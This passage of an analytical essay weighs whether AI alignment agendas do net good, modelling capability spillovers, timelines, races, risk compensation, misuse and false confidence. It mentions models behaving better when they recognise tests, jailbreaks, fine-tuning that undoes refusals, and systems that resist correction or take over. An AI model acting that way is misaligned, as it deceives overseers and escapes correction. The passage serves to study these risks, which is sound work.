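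The main score was how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result a method closed. Because the score was a geometric mean over several benchmarks, a method had to improve on every benchmark to score above zero. In one comparison on sycophancy, the full system closed 29.4% of the gap. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents' methods outperformed the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers, but the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

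Chen and colleagues measured capabilities with tests of general knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following. General knowledge scores held level or rose for eight of the ten methods they reported. Mathematics scores did so for seven, but fell by 10 points for the method against reward hacking. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them.

All ten methods lowered instruction-following scores, but all ten passed the study's capability check, which rejected a method only if its confidence interval lay entirely below the original model's. With 200 or 300 questions per test, this usually required a drop of more than 11 to 13 points. No single fall in instruction-following is conclusive, but if rises and falls were equally likely, all ten scores would fall only about once in a thousand times. That figure overstates the evidence a little,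 because several runs began with the same model and all used the same prompts, but the loss is probably real. Comparing the models' answers prompt by prompt would have detected smaller changes than the check did.

These methods seem to make small models safer and slightly less capable, which is the opposite of a spillover. This loss of capability may also reduce B, because a company is less likely to adopt a method that makes its product worse at following instructions.

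The study did not test for a spillover from the agents themselves. The agents improve whatever score they receive, so another team could give them capabilities benchmarks instead. Chen and colleagues worry that automated research may improve alignment more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to obtain. The published code might therefore contribute more to t than any of the training methods the agents found. Its contribution depends on whether capabilities researchers already had equally good tools.

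### From benchmark scores to B

A 30% improvement on a deception benchmark is not a 30% reduction in the risk of catastrophe from deception. To get from one to the other, an evaluator needs several more numbers. In this illustration, deception accounts for 1 percentage point of catastrophic risk and the method removes 30% of it in tests. Half of that improvement carries over to the most advanced models in use, the developers who adopt the method account for 40% of the risk, and companies would have fixed 70% of the problem anyway. Then

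B = 1 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.018 points

Only the 30% figure could come from an experiment like Chen and colleagues'. Even that may be too high, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. In November 2026, METR's *Notes* reported that recent models are getting better at telling alignment tests from capability tests, often because the setting looks fake or the task looks like a trap.

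Another of Chen and colleagues' experiments allows a rough comparison with what a company would do anyway. An agent using Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours trying to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Its best method scored 65% in a behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The agent used only about 2,400 training examples, so its method could save a company a great deal of work, but it didn't produce a safer model than Anthropic's own training did.

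With a B of 0.018 points and an h of 0.10 points per month, the agenda breaks even at a speedup of 0.18 months, or five and a half days. If effective compute grows thirtyfold a year, that speedup corresponds to a CEG of about 1.05, equivalent to using 5% more computing power in training. On the maths benchmark from the process supervision study, 5% more computing power would raise the score by about 0.2 percentage points. Detecting a difference that small by comparing two models' average scores would take about a million questions, and Chen and colleagues' tests had 200 or 300. Researchers could probably detect a gain this small more easily in pretraining loss, but only if the spillover affected pretraining.

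## Estimating how much harm faster AI progress does

The h in the worked examples, 0.10 percentage points of risk for each month by which dangerous capabilities arrive earlier, was only an illustration. A real estimate has to combine at least three quantities:

h = s − r − c

Here, s is how much one more month of preparation would lower the risk from AI, r is the risk from other causes, such as engineered pandemics, during an extra month without advanced AI to help, and c is any added danger from a delay that ends in a sudden catch-up. People who agree that safety research is valuable can still disagree about the sign of h, because r and c both count against delay.

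### What a month of preparation buys

McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, guessed that a superintelligent AI built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. He also guessed that each further year of alignment research would lower that risk by about 1 percentage point, which makes s about 0.083 points a month. He also supports the yearly figure by estimating that the problem would take about 50 years to solve, but this is the same guess restated.

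McAleese assumes that risk falls by the same amount each month. He expects researchers to solve the easy problems first, which would make later months worth less. But he also expects the field to grow and to learn more about which kinds of AI system will matter, which would make later months worth more. He guesses that these effects roughly cancel. If they don't, a month in 2026 could be worth much more or much less than a month in 2022.

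He didn't apply the figure to alignment research itself, which he thought unlikely to backfire.

### Research that more people can't hurry

An average rate of progress can obscure a bottleneck. For example, in a simple model by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, it takes 1,000 person-years of research to align artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual work people can. Many people can share 900 of those person-years, so 180 researchers could finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people help. Researchers can work on all four at once, but the whole job still takes at least 25 years.

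If AGI is 26 years away, the four long pieces can be finished with one year to spare. An agenda that completes all 900 person-years of shared work but brings AGI forward by two years leaves only 24 years, which is too little time to finish them.

Soares thinks observing how current systems behave is mostly work that people can do in parallel. He thinks theoretical understanding is more sequential, because a field sometimes needs a new generation to abandon a bad framing, perhaps several times. So when researchers defend a project by saying it advances alignment more than capabilities, he suspects they are giving up scarce time for sequential work in exchange for parallel work, which is plentiful. He doesn't object to all alignment research that might advance capabilities, and he is more favourable to such research when it is theoretical.

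The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that AGI is 26 years away. In this model, losing two years would do no harm if AGI were 40 years away. It would also make no difference if AGI were ten years away, because nobody would have finished the sequential work anyway. Even if AGI is 26 years away, an agenda that brings it half a month closer uses up only part of the spare year. Twenty-four such agendas would use all of it, and a twenty-fifth would leave too little time to finish the sequential work.

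Because the date is uncertain, every agenda does some of this harm. Suppose, for illustration, that AGI is equally likely to arrive any time from 20 to 40 years from now, and that catastrophe is certain if it arrives before the 25 years are up. Making every possible date a month earlier then adds a 1 in 240 chance that AGI arrives too early, so h is 0.42 percentage points. If the range were 2 to 20 years, h would be zero, because AGI would arrive too early even without the speedup.

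### How fast the baseline is moving

Recent evidence from Anthropic affects estimates of both the time left and the speed of research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks of work with internal data and staff interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the evaluators think Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. An index of benchmark scores gives 1.9 times, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4.

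METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Outsiders can't fully check either judgement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimate surprised people. One forecaster, Ryan Greenblatt, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

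When AI progress is 1.9 times as fast, a capability spillover that would once have brought it forward by half a month brings it forward by only about 0.26 months, or eight days. If h is still 0.10 points a month, the harm falls from 0.050 to 0.026 points. But if safety research has also become 1.9 times as productive, h rises to 0.19 points a month and the harm is 0.050 again. With less time left overall, h may be even higher.

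The harm from faster AI progress depends on whether safety research has sped up as much as capabilities research. METR planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between the two, which would have helped answer this question, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check midway.

A lost month does harm mostly by leaving less time to prepare for later systems. The faster pace does not mean that today's models are very dangerous, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe.

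### When AI systems do the sequential work

Soares's model assumes that nothing can shorten the 25 years, but Cotra (2026) gives a reason to doubt this in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Only the algorithmic part of effective compute is growing unusually fast, so she estimates that algorithms must improve two to three times as fast as before to double overall progress. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, the speedup in labour has to be the square of the speedup in algorithms, or about four to nine times. Since easy ideas run out sooner at the faster pace, she puts the labour speedup needed by now at perhaps ten times, though she calls this very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelve times.

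Cotra compares this to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. Hiring ten times as many people would not have the same effect. If AI sped up all of Soares's sequential work this much, it would take two and a half years instead of 25.

Some of the alignment work may be hard to speed up with AI. One reader of a note by METR's Thomas Kwa on Anthropic's coding speedup calculates that if half of a researcher's time goes on things other than code, and the two can't replace each other, even instant coding could at most double output. If AI speeds up half of the sequential alignment work tenfold and doesn't affect the rest, the 25 years of work would take 12.5 plus 1.25 years, or 13.75. At 1.9 times the old pace, 26 years of AI progress would take 13.7 years, so alignment would miss the deadline by about three weeks. If AI could speed up 90% of the work tenfold,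 researchers would finish in under five years, almost nine years before the deadline.

Nobody has measured this share for alignment theory. Cotra's tenfold figure comes from capabilities research, where researchers can quickly check whether an idea worked by running a benchmark. There is no such test for a new theoretical framing, so the share is probably lower for alignment theory.

### Late safety work and catching up

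A common reply to Soares is that the most useful safety work will come late, because more capable systems give researchers something closer to the real problem to study and can do some of the research themselves. *Against racing to AGI* sets out this argument before opposing it. Soares considers a similar argument, that much more money and talent will go into alignment once the danger is obvious, and answers that it works only if little of the research is sequential.

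*Against racing to AGI* argues instead that if AI development is twice as fast, companies replace each generation of models twice as quickly, so safety researchers have half as long to work with each one. These invented figures show how this is consistent with late work being more productive.

| Stage of AI development | Months | Safety progress per month | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers questions | 12 | 1 | 12 |
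| AI assists researchers | 12 | 2 | 24 |
| AI does research | 12 | 5 | 60 |

The three stages produce 96 units of safety progress. If every stage went twice as fast, the total would fall to 48, even though the late work would still be the most productive.

A small spillover may do much less harm, depending on which month it removes. If an agenda shortens the first stage by a month, the other two stages start a month earlier but last as long as before, so only 1 unit is lost. Shortening the last stage by a month loses 5 units.

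The same figures can make delay harmful. Suppose that nobody pursues the agenda, so the first stage lasts 13 months. Companies keep buying chips, so when someone finds the missing method during the last stage, the companies make up 0.8 months of the delay. Safety progress is 13 + 24 + 56, or 93 units. Dangerous capabilities arrive slightly later than they would have with the agenda, but the world is less prepared for them, so the agenda's speedup is a benefit in this case. If companies had caught up during the first stage instead, the total would have been 96.2 units, and the speedup would have been slightly harmful.

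Catching up can also be dangerous because it is abrupt. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a method that arrives a month late is used with about 14% more compute than if it had arrived on time, and one that arrives a year late is used with five times as much. A 14% jump would hardly surprise anyone, so abruptness matters more for long pauses than for single agendas. But losing productive research time late on can outweigh the gain from even a very short delay.

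McAleese worries that cheap, plentiful hardware would let more organisations build superintelligence, which would make races worse and coordination harder. In a 2026 essay, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, estimates how long a pause would take to have a similar effect by letting rivals catch up with the leader. He starts from an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Carlsmith expects algorithms to improve more slowly during a pause, so catching up may take longer.

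### Other dangers in the meantime

Waiting also means living longer with risks that safe superintelligence might remove. Using estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, McAleese calculates that natural disasters, nuclear war and environmental damage together pose about 0.003 percentage points of existential risk a year. That is about 1/300 of the 1 point by which he estimates a year of alignment research reduces risk. Engineered pandemics and other future technologies pose a larger risk, about 8% over the century. Spread evenly, that is 0.08 points a year, or about a twelfth of the reduction from alignment research. But McAleese points out that these risks could be rising, in which case hurrying might be right.

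Carlsmith discusses a 2026 model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom of when developing superintelligence would be best for people alive today. They have more to lose by waiting, because many would die of ordinary causes before superintelligence could extend their lives. Bostrom concludes that they should want a slowdown of at most a few years, even if the initial risk from AI is very high, because the best length of delay depends mainly on how fast the risk falls.

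A simplified version shows why the answer depends so much on whose risk is counted. Let R be the risk from AI if it arrives after T years of delay, and d the yearly risk from everything else. The chance of surviving both is

P = (1 − R) × e^(−dT)

A little more delay raises P as long as R falls by more than d × (1 − R) per year of delay. We multiply d by 1 − R because an earlier arrival helps only if the AI turns out to be safe. This illustration assumes that R starts at 20% and halves with every five years of delay, and that catching up does no harm.

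| Yearly risk from other causes | h with no delay (points per month) | Delay at which h reaches zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (Carlsmith's figure for existential risks other than AI) | 0.22 | 24 years |
| 0.75% (Carlsmith's figure for an average person's death) | 0.18 | 10 years |
| 2.5% (Bostrom's figure for an average person's death) | 0.06 | 2 years |

The best delay ranges from two years to 24, even though AI becomes safer at the same rate in every row. Beyond the best delay, h is negative, so people can disagree about its sign because they disagree about how far along the path the world is. Carlsmith thinks Bostrom's 2.5% is too high and that at least a few years of delay would be worthwhile. The first row applies to an agenda's net effect, measured in catastrophic risk avoided. A funder who mainly cares about people alive today should use a lower h.

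### Races and restraint

Faster progress can also change how rivals treat each other. In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with the usual argument for racing, in which two countries each choose whether to race or hold back. Each gets a payoff of 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country therefore does better by racing, whatever its rival does.

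Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower a country's payoff to 1 if both countries race, because of the risk of catastrophe, and to 3 if it races alone, because a lead may not bring lasting dominance. They say that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy, but it still never does worse than holding back. A country gets 3 either way if its rival holds back, and if its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. If the rival races with probability p, the expected payoff is 3 − 2p for racing and 3 − 3p for holding back.

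Their case therefore depends on another of their arguments, that racing makes the rival more likely to race. If racing raised the chance of the rival racing from 50% to 90%, racing would be worth 1.2 and holding back 1.5. These figures are only illustrative, because they intend only the order of the payoffs to matter.

In one of Carlsmith's examples, holding back is easier to sustain. The risk of extinction is 50% if one country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its less careful rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Each country has good reason to rush if it expects the other to rush, but may well prefer to hold back if the other holds back too.

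With these numbers, a spillover could change the risk far more by affecting the race than by reducing research time. If it made joint restraint 1 point less likely, and the more careful country then built first, it would add 0.4 points of risk, as much as four months of speedup at an h of 0.10. If both countries were going to rush anyway, a spillover that reached only the more careful one and made it 5 points more likely to win would lower the risk by 0.5 points, but published research usually reaches both.

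Carlsmith thinks an ideally coordinated world would probably spend several years on restraint, but he lists ways real restraint could backfire. Countries might concentrate power in a single AI project, or let authoritarian rivals catch up. Clumsy rules might provoke a backlash without making anyone safer. Enforcing limits on algorithms might require frightening levels of surveillance. Countries might also have to share secrets to judge whether a rival's next system is safe, and those secrets could speed up covert projects.

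Most of these problems come from making people slow down. If a team doesn't pursue an agenda, nobody needs inspectors or a treaty, so Carlsmith's worries about restraint are weak evidence that h is low for an agenda.

The case for a pause doesn't apply directly either. Carlsmith most wants the option to stop when evidence shows that it is necessary. AI leaders also warn, in a statement reproduced in Jack Clark's newsletter, that society "may need the option to buy time". A month gained then might come when AI is already doing much of the safety research, a stage at which the table values a month at 5 units. An agenda's spillover may lose us only a month from the stage at which a month is worth 1 unit.

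### The break-even value

An evaluator can often avoid estimating h exactly by asking how large it would have to be to make the agenda harmful. Setting the net effect to zero gives

B − h × t − H = 0, so h* = (B − H) / t

If the agenda speeds up AI, its net effect is positive when h is below h*. For the illustrative agenda, which speeds up AI by half a month, h* is (0.10 − 0.02) / 0.5, or 0.16 points a month. If the speedup is a whole month, h* is 0.08 points a month.

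| Assumption about faster progress | h | Net effect if t = 0.5 | Net effect if t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay leads to a worse catch-up (invented figure) | −0.02 | +0.090 | +0.100 |
| McAleese's guess | 0.083 | +0.038 | −0.003 |
| Soares's model with AGI 20 to 40 years away | 0.42 | −0.13 | −0.34 |

With half a month of speedup, the agenda would still do good even if McAleese's guess were almost twice as high. With a whole month, the guess is just above the break-even value, and the difference is far smaller than the error in the guess.

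If an agenda's other harms exceed its safety gain, h* is negative, and the agenda does good only if faster progress lowers risk by enough to make up the difference. An agenda that slows AI down has a negative t, so it does good when h is above h* rather than below it.

B and h also tend to rise and fall together. Someone who thinks a month of safety research removes a lot of risk should expect a good agenda to remove a lot of risk too, and a lost month to cost a lot. Suppose that an agenda produces as much safety progress as the whole field makes in x months. If s is what a month of the field's work is worth, and other risks and catching up are small enough to ignore, then B = s × x, h = s and

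N = s × (x − t) − H

Leaving aside other harms, whether an agenda does more good than harm depends only on whether it adds more months of safety research than it takes away, so we can judge this without knowing how much risk a month of research removes.

Ten people of average productivity, working for a year in a field of 1,000, do a hundredth of the field's yearly work, equivalent to 0.12 months of work by the whole field. Their agenda therefore does more good than harm only if it brings dangerous capabilities forward by less than four days. By the same calculation, if s is 0.10, the illustrative agenda's safety gain of 0.10 points equals a month of the field's work, or a year's work by 83 average researchers. Only a very unusual small team could achieve that.

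The shortcut fails if Soares is right about the bottleneck, because x and t then measure different things. An agenda could add many months' worth of behavioural experiments and still do harm by taking a few weeks from theoretical work that adding people can't speed up.

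## Harms that do not come from faster progress

An alignment agenda can make a catastrophe more likely without making dangerous capabilities arrive any sooner. For example, it might persuade a company to use a system it otherwise wouldn't have used, or make AI more useful to criminals. H stands for these harms in the formula for net effect. The worked examples so far set H at 0.02 percentage points, but it can be larger than the safety gain.

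### Safer systems get used more

Suppose a developer has built a powerful system and will deploy it only if the chance of disaster is below 20%. Without further research the chance is 30%, so the system stays unused and poses no risk. One research agenda would cut the chance to 15%, and another, at the same cost, would cut it to 5%. The developer would deploy the system after either one, so the risk would rise from zero to 15% or 5%. A funder who compared the agendas only with each other would choose the second and do harm, because funding neither would keep the risk at zero.

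These figures are invented, and a 20% threshold may seem absurdly high, but a developer that keeps the profits and bears only a small part of the harm will accept more risk than the public would.

The result can change if a rival would deploy a similar system with a 30% chance of disaster. The table gives the total risk, assuming two deployed systems fail independently.

| What the rival does | Doing nothing | First agenda | Second agenda |
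|---|---|---|---|
| There is no rival | 0% | 15% | 5% |
| Deploys only if the developer doesn't | 30% | 15% | 5% |
| Deploys anyway and uses the research | 30% | 27.8% | 9.8% |
| Deploys anyway and ignores the research | 30% | 40.5% | 33.5% |

Both agendas now reduce risk in the two middle rows. In the last row they do harm, because the world ends up with two risky systems instead of one. So besides asking whether someone else would have deployed anyway, an evaluator has to ask whether the safer system would replace the rival's or be added to it, and whether the rival would use the research.

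If the rival might step in only when the developer holds back, the first agenda reduces risk if the chance of the rival stepping in is above 50%, and the second reduces risk if that chance is above about 17%.

A deployment threshold also makes small agendas hard to judge. An agenda that cuts the chance of disaster from 30% to 24% changes nothing by itself, but a second one of the same size would lower the chance to 18% and trigger deployment. If the chance had started at 18%, either agenda would have made a deployed system safer.

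### How much of a safety gain people take back

Risk compensation is people's tendency to take more risks when an activity becomes safer. *Notes on risk compensation* cites a 1975 study by Sam Peltzman, who found that drivers largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. The evidence seems especially strong in NASCAR racing. Many studies of other activities have found little or no compensation, possibly because people take years to notice that something has become safer. That explanation may be true, but it makes the theory hard to refute.

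The post sets out a simple model of a single AI developer. S is the amount of safety work that others have done, and C is how capable a system the developer deploys, or how widely. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is e^(−C/S). A catastrophe is worth zero to the developer and survival is worth C + k, where k is the value of a world in which it deploys nothing risky. The developer therefore maximises

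U = (C + k) × e^(−C/S)

Raising C by a small amount increases the value of survival in proportion to 1/(C + k) and reduces the chance of survival in proportion to 1/S. The developer stops raising C when these two effects are equal in size, at C = S − k. If S is below k, the developer deploys nothing. The next table sets k at 1 for illustration. In the last two columns, C cannot go above 3.

| Safety work (S) | C with no limit | Chance of catastrophe | C with a limit of 3 | Chance of catastrophe |
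|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 39% | 1 | 39% |
| 4 | 3 | 53% | 3 | 53% |
| 10 | 9 | 59% | 3 | 26% |
| 30 | 29 | 62% | 3 | 10% |

With no limit on C, more safety work always increases risk. If k were zero, the developer would exactly cancel the research's safety gains, and the chance of catastrophe would stay at 63% however much safety work anyone did. Safety work would steadily reduce risk only if k were negative, which would mean the developer thought life without AI was worse than a catastrophe.

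With a limit, safety improvements first raise risk and then lower it, much as they did in aviation. Hardly anyone would fly if aeroplanes were as dangerous as the Wright brothers' prototypes, so early safety improvements led to more crashes by making flying popular. Later improvements made each flight much safer, because airlines have little to gain from flying recklessly.

In this model, an agenda backfires when the developer would rather hold back than have a catastrophe, and fear of one is keeping its deployment far below what it would otherwise be. A commenter doubts the second condition holds for AI, because developers were not showing much restraint. The post's author agrees that they probably weren't at the time, but thinks there is a good chance this will change as systems become more dangerous. He also expects compensation to be incomplete in most cases, partly because developers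 need time to respond.

### What competition adds

Competition gives companies another reason to trade safety gains for performance. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* describes a model by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova and others in which companies choose between the two. Suppose researchers find a cheap way to align many systems and share it with everyone. Each company could keep its performance the same and become safer, or build a riskier system to beat its rivals. If they all build riskier systems, those systems may be as dangerous as before.

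Whether companies trade safety gains for performance depends on how far they are from a performance boundary, the level beyond which further improvement is prohibitively expensive. Companies at the boundary can't make this trade, so safety research always reduces risk. When companies are well below it, competition may wipe out a small safety gain completely, and only the largest gains are certain to help.

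In this model, a safety gain can raise total risk, but only if it applies at every level of performance and a particular formula determines the winner. Modeling Cooperation calls this result "highly unlikely to apply in practice".

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Trager and Allan Dafoe, gives more prominence to increases in risk. It models two states racing to use a dangerous technology. In each period, a state can wait until it understands the technology better, or deploy a version that is either safer or more powerful. A small safety improvement can lead a state to deploy a more dangerous version than it otherwise would. Once the technology is safe enough, any further improvement reduces risk. That point comes sooner when the states are more hostile to each other, because a hostile state needs less encouragement to deploy a risky version.

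Both models imply that safety research is most reliably useful when developers are already reckless, and that a modest agenda is more likely to do harm when they are more cautious. But these theoretical results don't show how much of a safety gain real AI companies would offset by taking more risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) supports the assumption that competition affects how much risk people take, since players who were behind chose unsafe development more often.

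### Research that only careful developers use

Uneven adoption of safeguards can also cause harm. According to *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)*, cautious companies voluntarily adopt new safeguards and slow down, while reckless ones ignore them and take the lead. The post describes the claim that safety slows companies down as "perhaps the weakest" of the argument's premises.

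Suppose a careful developer has a 60% chance of winning the race and, if it wins, a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Its reckless rival has a 40% chance of winning and, if it wins, a 30% chance of causing one, so the total risk is 18%. An agenda halves the careful developer's risk to 5% but slows it down. The agenda still reduces total risk unless the careful developer's chance of winning falls below 48%. The argument is therefore an objection to safeguards that cause long delays and reduce risk only a little, but not to methods that make products better, such as RLHF.

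Giving a careful developer an advantage can also reduce safety. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled competitors that divide their computing power between safety and performance. A big enough subsidy to one competitor makes disaster very unlikely, because that competitor can win easily while still devoting a lot of computing power to safety. But subsidizing a developer only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals often makes the outcome less safe. An alignment method that one company keeps to itself might have a similar effect, because it frees computing power that the company can use for performance.

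### Obedient systems and malicious people

According to *Misalignment or misuse?*, some catastrophes that malicious people could cause with AI may require the AI to be aligned. Someone trying to seize power with AI, for example, would need a system that faithfully carried out a long plan, which a misaligned system might not do.

A simple formula shows when this outweighs the benefit. Let p be the chance that a powerful system is aligned, m the chance of an AI takeover if it isn't, and u the chance of catastrophic misuse if it is. Then

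risk = (1 − p) × m + p × u

Raising p reduces risk only if m is greater than u. If m is 20% and u is 5%, an agenda that raises p by 10 percentage points removes 1.5 points of risk. If u is instead 25%, the same agenda adds 0.5 points. These figures are invented, and nobody has good estimates of m or u.

The size of u depends partly on who can do what to a model. Anyone who can talk to a chatbot can try to trick it with a jailbreak. Changing its behaviour with RLHF requires permission to train it further, and editing its internal representations requires access to its inner workings. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that define it, lets anyone do all three. The people who build the model can do so anyway, so safeguards against users offer little protection against them.

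Evidence that AI makes catastrophic misuse easier is mixed. *Misalignment or misuse?* cites two studies in which people planning a biological attack with a language model and internet access did not produce significantly more viable plans than people with internet access alone. It also cites company reports from 2025 suggesting that newer models give more help. None of this evidence shows how much of the help comes from alignment, but the researchers who developed constitutional AI acknowledged that their method makes it easier to train "pernicious systems".

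Developers reply that they use the same methods to train models to refuse harmful requests. But a small amount of further training can undo this, and a model never trained to be helpful would probably be much less dangerous to begin with.

Some kinds of research might avoid the tradeoff. Robustness research tries to keep a model's behaviour stable under hostile inputs, so it lowers u without making the model more obedient. Its benefit is p multiplied by the reduction in u, so it becomes more valuable as alignment becomes more likely to succeed. Researchers could also try to align AI with everyone's interests rather than one operator's, or build systems that resist misuse. But a system that resists its operators may also resist correction, which many safety researchers want AI systems to accept.

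### Alignment methods as tools for censorship

*The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) argues that some governments and companies already misuse alignment methods. China's internet regulator reportedly requires developers to test their models with 20,000 to 70,000 questions and to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse. About half of those prompts concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Journalists watched one Chinese model, Yi-large, write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal.

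Ball and Hackemann's main example from outside China is Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot. Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers he disagreed with, and Grok later promoted claims of a white genocide in South Africa. The changes apparently came from its system prompt, hidden instructions that a developer can rewrite in minutes. One instruction, to be more "politically incorrect", also led Grok to praise Hitler.

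These cases leave little doubt that powerful people want to control what AI systems say, but they are weaker evidence that alignment research helps them do it. Several of the Chinese methods rely on lists of banned keywords, which are much older than alignment research, and a government can also block foreign models, as China does. But Grok's behaviour shows that crude control has embarrassing side effects. Better alignment methods might let an owner change a model's opinions on one subject without affecting anything else, which would make it a more effective propaganda tool.

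Making models robust to jailbreaks protects against malicious users, but it can also help malicious designers. Ball and Hackemann discuss the view that jailbreaks are "freedom insurance", because people under a repressive government can use them to get around censorship, as they do with VPNs. A method that defeats every jailbreak would stop both terrorists and dissidents from using them, so its net effect would depend on whether malicious users or malicious designers are the greater danger.

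Most censorship is not a catastrophe in the sense used for N, so it belongs in H only to the extent that it makes something like a permanent dictatorship more likely. An evaluator could report the rest separately. Ball and Hackemann want alignment research to continue, but with independent audits, better tests for censorship and more competition between models. They cite reported suicides that they attribute to poorly aligned chatbots, and they expect failures to become more serious as AI systems act with less supervision.

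### Systems that only seem safe

An alignment method may work just well enough that people trust it more than they should. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) proposes that alignment training shifts risk from harmful answers, which are easy to see and test for, to things people rarely check, such as how AI systems behave in groups. Critics often say that RLHF in particular hides problems.

False confidence does harm only when it changes what someone does. Suppose a shallow fix lowers a system's true chance of disaster from 30% to 25%, but test results lead the developer to estimate 10%. If the developer would have deployed the system anyway, the fix still removes 5 points of risk. But if the developer deploys only when the estimated risk is below 20%, the fix adds 25 points, because the developer deploys a system it would otherwise have held back.

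A company may also drop other protections. In another invented example, a system poses 10 points of risk and a monitor catches 60% of its failures, leaving 4 points. A new training method prevents 20% of the failures, and the company is reassured enough to switch off the monitor. The remaining risk doubles to 8 points, even though the method works as the researchers said it would.

Misplaced confidence can also make catastrophe more likely in the single-developer model. If S is 2 but the developer believes it is 4, the developer sets C at 3 instead of 1, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 39% to 78%. *Notes on risk compensation* points out that misperceptions can instead reduce risk compensation.

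Some safety research has the opposite effect because it shows how dangerous a system still is. The commenter who doubted that developers are holding back argues more broadly that much technical safety work helps people agree on how large the risks are, which makes it less likely that one unusually optimistic developer will press ahead alone. If so, an agenda that produces accurate tests as well as fixes should have a smaller H than one that produces only fixes.

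### Preventing small accidents

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, argue that safety measures can be dangerous even if they work as intended. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Chalk would help her climb higher, so the fall would kill her instead of breaking a few bones. Likewise, if AI is certain to fail eventually and failures get worse as AI becomes more powerful, a measure that postpones the first failure makes that failure worse.

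Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety measures could prevent failure altogether, because every safeguard depends on fallible people and equipment, and the required reliability keeps rising as AI becomes more powerful. They also think that even if safety kept pace with danger on average, it would sometimes fall behind, and a later lapse would do more damage.

A stronger reply is that an early AI accident, unlike the climber's fall, might not stop anyone from going further and building more powerful systems. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a terrorist who plans to destroy a village, then a town and then a city. Saving the village means that the first successful attack is a larger one, but it is still right to save it if the other attacks will happen anyway. Cappelen and colleagues accept that safety measures would be hard to assess in a case like this, though they doubt that AI is such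 a case.

The argument depends on whether a small disaster would make a large one less likely. Suppose that without an agenda there is a 40% chance of a small accident, which would frighten people into lowering the later risk of catastrophe from 10% to 7%. If the agenda prevents half of these accidents, it adds 0.6 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. To lower that risk overall, it would need to reduce it by more than 0.6 points in some other way. These figures are invented, and it is hard to guess how people would react to an accident that hasn't happened.

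Cappelen and colleagues are more favourable to measures that also make a fall less harmful, such as handles fixed to the rock that the climber can grab on her way down. The AI equivalent would be research that both makes failure less likely and limits the damage a failing system can do.

### AI welfare and near misses

Some objections concern harms that N doesn't measure. According to Schmied, if future AI systems have moral standing, preventing human extinction would be worth less than people usually assume, and work on controlling AI could cause a great deal of suffering. *Understand, align, cooperate* accepts that AI safety and AI welfare sometimes conflict, but argues that many of the best ways to protect AI systems would also protect people.

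People who focus on preventing extreme suffering worry that partial success at alignment could be worse than failure. A completely misaligned AI might have no interest in conscious beings, while an almost aligned one might create huge numbers of them and treat them badly. This argument is speculative, and it counts more against agendas that stop just short of success than against alignment itself. A commenter on Schmied's list suggests that the future as a whole could contain more bad than good, in which case helping humanity survive might do harm. Schmied doesn't count this against AI safety in particular, because an AI that replaced humanity would probably spread through the universe too.

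## Two cases: human-feedback training and interpretability

Researchers have argued about RLHF and interpretability in enough detail for an evaluator to put some numbers into the formula for net effect. RLHF was part of a huge commercial success, and researchers disagree about how much of that success would have happened without it. Interpretability has done little good or harm so far, so they argue mostly about what it would do if it worked.

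### Christiano's case for RLHF

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to the start of 2021, and in early 2023 he defended that work against critics in the safety community. When he started, most researchers he talked to thought that training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical. He didn't expect RLHF to be enough for very capable systems, because people struggle to judge the consequences of such systems' actions, and a system might behave well only until it could overpower its overseers. He wanted a working version so that researchers could see how it failed and build better methods on it, such as debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge.

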